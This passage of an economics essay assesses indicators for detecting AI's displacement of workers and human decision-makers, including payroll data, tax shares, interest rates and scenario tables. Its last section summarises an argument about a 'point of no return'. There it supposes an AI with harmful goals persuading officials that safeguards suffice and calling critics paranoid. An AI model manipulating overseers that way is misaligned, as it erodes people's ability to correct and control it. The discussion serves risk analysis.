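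Coyle and Poquiz suggest partnerships in which technology companies give statistical agencies anonymized data. A legal duty to report would be better for a warning system, because a company could leave a voluntary partnership just when its figures became alarming.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records come closer to showing whether AI is replacing people. A company can stop hiring beginners long before it lays off experienced staff, so young workers may be affected first. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had fallen 19 percent behind that of their less exposed peers.

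A gap of that size can open without many young people being out of work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people. If the exposed occupations lose 10 and the less exposed ones gain 11, employment in the exposed occupations is 90, which is 19 percent below the 111 it would have reached had it kept pace. Yet one more young person has a job than before. The gap is good evidence that young people's work is changing, but interpreting it also requires data on their total employment and pay.

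Economists also disagree about the cause and what comes next. Like the Federal Reserve staff, Korinek and colleagues see only "relatively muted" effects in economy-wide labor data, and they describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the company's model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, for example, people may buy so much more of it that law firms hire more people.

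Jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, may also have declined because companies hired too many people when interest rates were near zero. Comparing companies that adopted AI at different times would help separate this effect from that of AI. If each company hires fewer beginners soon after it adopts AI, whatever the year, interest rates are an unlikely cause.

### The share of taxes that comes from wages

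The share of tax revenue that comes from wages is a simple way to track how much a government depends on its citizens' work. A government that depends on this revenue needs its citizens to be productive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states pay little attention to their people.

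Korinek and colleagues describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, in which American growth reaches 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent respectively in the year to the start of 2030. Suppose GDP without AI would be 100, and the government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from labor income | 18.0 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
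| Tax from capital income | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| **Labor's share of revenue** | **75%** | **75%** | **72%** | **62%** |

*Calculated from Korinek and colleagues' estimates of labor and capital income. The tax rates are invented.*

The government collects about the same amount from wages in every scenario. Wages become a smaller share of its revenue because revenue from capital grows, so a finance ministry might see only good news.

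Labor's share of tax revenue would give a late warning, since it can hardly move before labor's share of income does. It can also fall for unrelated reasons. A stock market boom raises revenue from capital gains taxes, a payroll tax cut lowers labor's share immediately, and some owners take profit instead of salary. A lower share would not necessarily weaken democracy, either. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a strong democracy, although it built its democratic institutions before it found the oil.

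### AI's share of GDP, of decisions and of spending

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital. The closest existing measure is Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which is estimated from the cost of computing and was less than 1 percent of American GDP in 2025.

A low AI share of GDP would be weak evidence that little work has shifted to AI. When the accounting firm kept its fees the same, its AI supplier produced 11 percent of the two companies' combined value added, although the AI had taken over work that used to account for 71 percent of the firm's payroll. AI's share of GDP can also rise without AI replacing anyone, when companies spend more on training new models.

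Unlike the indicators above, two of the group's other proposals measure people's role as decision-makers. One is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Suppose an AI system ranks 100 investment proposals, and managers follow its advice on 98 of them. The managers formally made every decision, but they may have checked all 100 proposals carefully or thought about only two. An auditor could find out by adding a few clearly bad recommendations to the list and counting how many the managers caught.

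The other proposal is to measure unsupervised AI spending. Spending is easier to count because it is a sum of money, but the measure still needs a definition of supervision. If a partner at the accounting firm approves a yearly budget of $1 million for inputs and an AI system picks every supplier, the firm could report $1 million of unsupervised spending or none. Software has also traded shares and ordered inventory for years, so the measure would start above zero.

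Both measures could change early, because companies can hand decisions to AI systems before they cut jobs, or without cutting any. Both would also be easy to game. If a government taxed or limited AI decisions, companies could pay someone to approve them without review. Random audits would be harder to game than questionnaires, but no statistical agency appears to do anything similar.

### Nordhaus's tests and a monthly rerun

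Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", meaning runaway growth driven by information technology. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* reports that, by his estimates, four of the tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. The other two suggested that growth above 20 percent a year was at least a century away.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now reruns three of the tests every month, along with several new ones. Its July 2026 update found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

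| Nordhaus's test | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for labor | Left out, as current estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Left out, as the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology makes up more of capital | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
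| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | Left out, as no regular data exist |

The lab rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. For each one, it estimates how the indicator behaved, usually from 1997 to 2019, and then simulates later years as if any trend had stopped in 2010. Recent values in the top 5 percent of the simulations count as strong evidence, and those in the next 15 percent count as mild.

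Six of the 12 indicators show mild or strong evidence, clearly more than the 2.4 or so expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010, but several of the indicators overlap. The two that show strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, and both were rising long before generative AI. The lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so its result supports the view that production is relying more on capital, but not that AI has sped this up.

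The network-adjusted private capital share, one of the lab's additions, deserves more attention. It is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a server sells for $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 and buys $50 of chips from a company that pays $10 in wages and keeps $40. The two companies keep $70 in total, so the capital share is 70 percent.

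A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines without human labor, as a closed "production web" would need to. In electronics, the share has been flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier in the century. Unlike GDP growth, this measure could reveal a self-sufficient group of industries while the rest of the economy still looked normal.

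The lab also tracks electricity, which Coyle and Poquiz consider a useful sign of AI use because countries already measure it well. Growth in American electricity generation counts as mild evidence. But electricity use shows only how much computing is done, and it could stop rising if chips became more efficient, even as AI took over more work.

### Interest rates and investment as forecasts

All the indicators so far describe changes that have already begun. Financial markets might give an earlier warning, because investors try to anticipate such changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI to transform the economy. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or think AI might kill everyone, so borrowers have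 to offer higher rates to attract savings.

A simple version of the theory is

r = ρ + θg + x

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, g is 1.5 percent and x is zero, so the rate is 2.5 percent. If investors come to see a 10 percent chance that growth will be 15 percent, expected growth rises to 2.85 percent and the interest rate to 3.85 percent. This leaves out the effect of uncertainty itself, which can make people save more.

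When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that rates need not rise. If growth brings wonderful new products rather than more of the old ones, a dollar may be worth more to its owner later than today, which is a reason to save. People may also save because they expect to lose their jobs to AI. The theory treats everyone as one average person, but if AI enriched a few owners, most people might expect to consume less. Fear of extinction may not make people spend freely either, because savings matter only in futures where their owner survives.

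Interest rates are available immediately and are hard to manipulate for long, except by central banks. But they also rise when governments borrow more or investors fear tighter monetary policy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the 10-year real rate as neutral in an earlier version of its tracker and as mild evidence in the July 2026 version. It described the data in the same words both times, so the move was probably small. Even a clear rise would not show whether people were about to lose importance, because fast growth with widely shared ownership could push rates up just as much.

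Technology companies' investment is a more dramatic signal. Wachter and Wachter observe in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in step with this spending, so it should reveal what they expect. In the paper's model, investment on this scale fits a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

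These companies know more about AI than most bond investors do. But they may also be investing because they fear falling behind one another, in which case they could all be wrong.

### Who has the data, and how soon

Government surveys mostly collect figures on jobs, hours, pay and whether a business uses AI at all. AI companies hold the records of what customers ask their systems to do, and the customers hold the records of which decisions and purchases they leave to AI. Payroll processors have detailed hiring records, which researchers can use only with permission.

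Publication delays vary widely. The US Treasury reports taxes withheld from paychecks every business day. Monthly job figures usually come out about a week after the month ends, and the first estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends. The labor share takes slightly longer, and agencies then revise both. Results from the American Time Use Survey come out around six months after the year they cover. BEA produces its most detailed tables of what industries buy from each other only about every five years.

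| Indicator | Human role it tracks | How early it would move | Likely false alarms | Data today | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and time-use surveys | Worker | Before layoffs | AI that only helps staff | Not collected regularly | Fairly |
| AI usage records | Worker, indirectly | Before layoffs | New uses, customers changing supplier | Held by AI companies | No |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Worker | Before wider layoffs | Ordinary hiring slumps | Payroll records, monthly surveys | Yes |
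| Wages' share of tax revenue | Earner | Late | Stock booms, tax changes | Frequent tax receipts | Partly |
| AI's share of GDP | None directly | Early | Investment booms | Rough estimates | Partly |
| Major decisions made by AI | Decision-maker | Possibly before job losses | Careful managers who agree with the AI | Held by companies | No |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Decision-maker | Possibly before job losses | Older trading and ordering software | Held by companies | No |
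| Nordhaus's tests | Worker and earner | Mostly late | Trends older than AI | Public | Yes |
| Interest rates | None directly | Possibly first | Government borrowing, monetary policy | Public, daily | Mostly |

No indicator passes every test. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is the best one available now, and task surveys would be the most useful addition for tracking people as workers. Company records have no good substitute for tracking decisions. The national accounts cover people's role as buyers better than any of these indicators, through consumption per person and consumption's share of GDP.

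### Telling Anthropic's scenarios apart

The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give a way to check which indicators would be useful soon. They are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. All three start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026, and according to the paper, almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
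| Share of work involving AI, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Share of work involving AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of AI use that replaces people's work on a task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share, 2030 (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers, 2030 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Effect of AI on cognitive pay relative to other pay, 2030 | −0.7% | −6% | −34% |

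*The figures for 2028 and for relative pay are calculated from Korinek and colleagues' numbers.*

The growth rate of AI use would be the earliest indicator of which path the economy is on. The share of work involving AI, 1.4 percent in mid-2026, would rise by about 36 percent a year on the modest path, double each year on the substantial path and triple each year on the extreme path. A survey could detect these differences within about a year even if it got the level wrong, as long as it made the same error each time.

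An indicator that gives earlier warning would have to count tasks. Korinek and McKelvey's quality-adjusted volume of AI output also rises when models improve, so it would suggest the extreme path even if AI were doing only slightly more of people's work than before.

The share of AI use that replaces people's work differs between the scenarios from the start. The Economic Index figures for Claude's website fit the modest scenario, and those for businesses' own software fit the substantial one. Delegation becoming the norm in both would point toward the extreme scenario only if overall use were also growing fast.

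GDP would be a poor early guide. Anthropic says AI's effect in the modest scenario would be hard to see in macroeconomic data. An early acceleration in the substantial scenario could also be hard to distinguish from a normal good year. BEA revised growth in the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points, more than twice the 0.4 points that AI adds to growth in 2030 in the modest scenario.

Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were increasing. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Comparing cognitive workers with everyone else helps reveal them, because a rise in interest rates or oil prices affects both groups, although not equally.

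The comparison needs both pay and unemployment, because either figure alone could miss a large labor market shock. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts freely, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6 percent in 2030, but their pay is 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, their pay is 2.8 percent higher than it would be without AI, but 24 percent of them are unemployed.

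The model leaves out advanced robots and any fall in consumer demand, and it assumes that AI use follows smooth curves. It also does not measure who has control. The numbers in the table would be the same if people approved every important decision on the extreme path, or if AI made most of them on the substantial path.

### Losing influence before GDP moves

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to relying on GDP at all. In his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI years before economic growth speeds up. He calls this the "point of no return".

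His main reason is that growth and political power may require different abilities. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than millions of workers, and companies need time to design products and build factories. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but it might be enough to put one political faction in charge. An AI system with harmful goals might achieve them without seizing power, by persuading officials that existing safeguards work and that the people calling for more are paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, so little of the technology would reach the market.

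Kokotajlo cites a historical precedent in which European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world GDP did not really pick up until around 1850. He calls his view a strong opinion, lightly held, and accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a more gradual course, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. On Anthropic's extreme path, the American economy would be growing fast enough by 2030 to double every four and a half years, almost as fast as Christiano's four-year doubling.

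In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agrees that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world GDP, because growth would probably accelerate there first. He thinks most of his argument still holds.

The objection is convincing against GDP but weaker against other indicators. In his own example, world GDP did not reveal European expansion in 1700, but a count of European forts and harbors on the coasts of Africa and Asia would have shown it clearly.

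A broad economic dependence on AI would leave similar traces, because businesses first have to buy AI, reorganize their work around it and stop training people to do the same jobs. Usage records, task surveys and data on the hiring of beginners should show these steps well before growth reaches 10 percent. If someone collects these data, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore easier to detect than a sudden takeover.

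A small group using a powerful AI system in secret would leave much fainter traces. It would replace few workers, sell nothing and appear in no business survey. Electricity records might show the data center, but not what the system was doing. Finding that out would take inspections and tests of the system itself.
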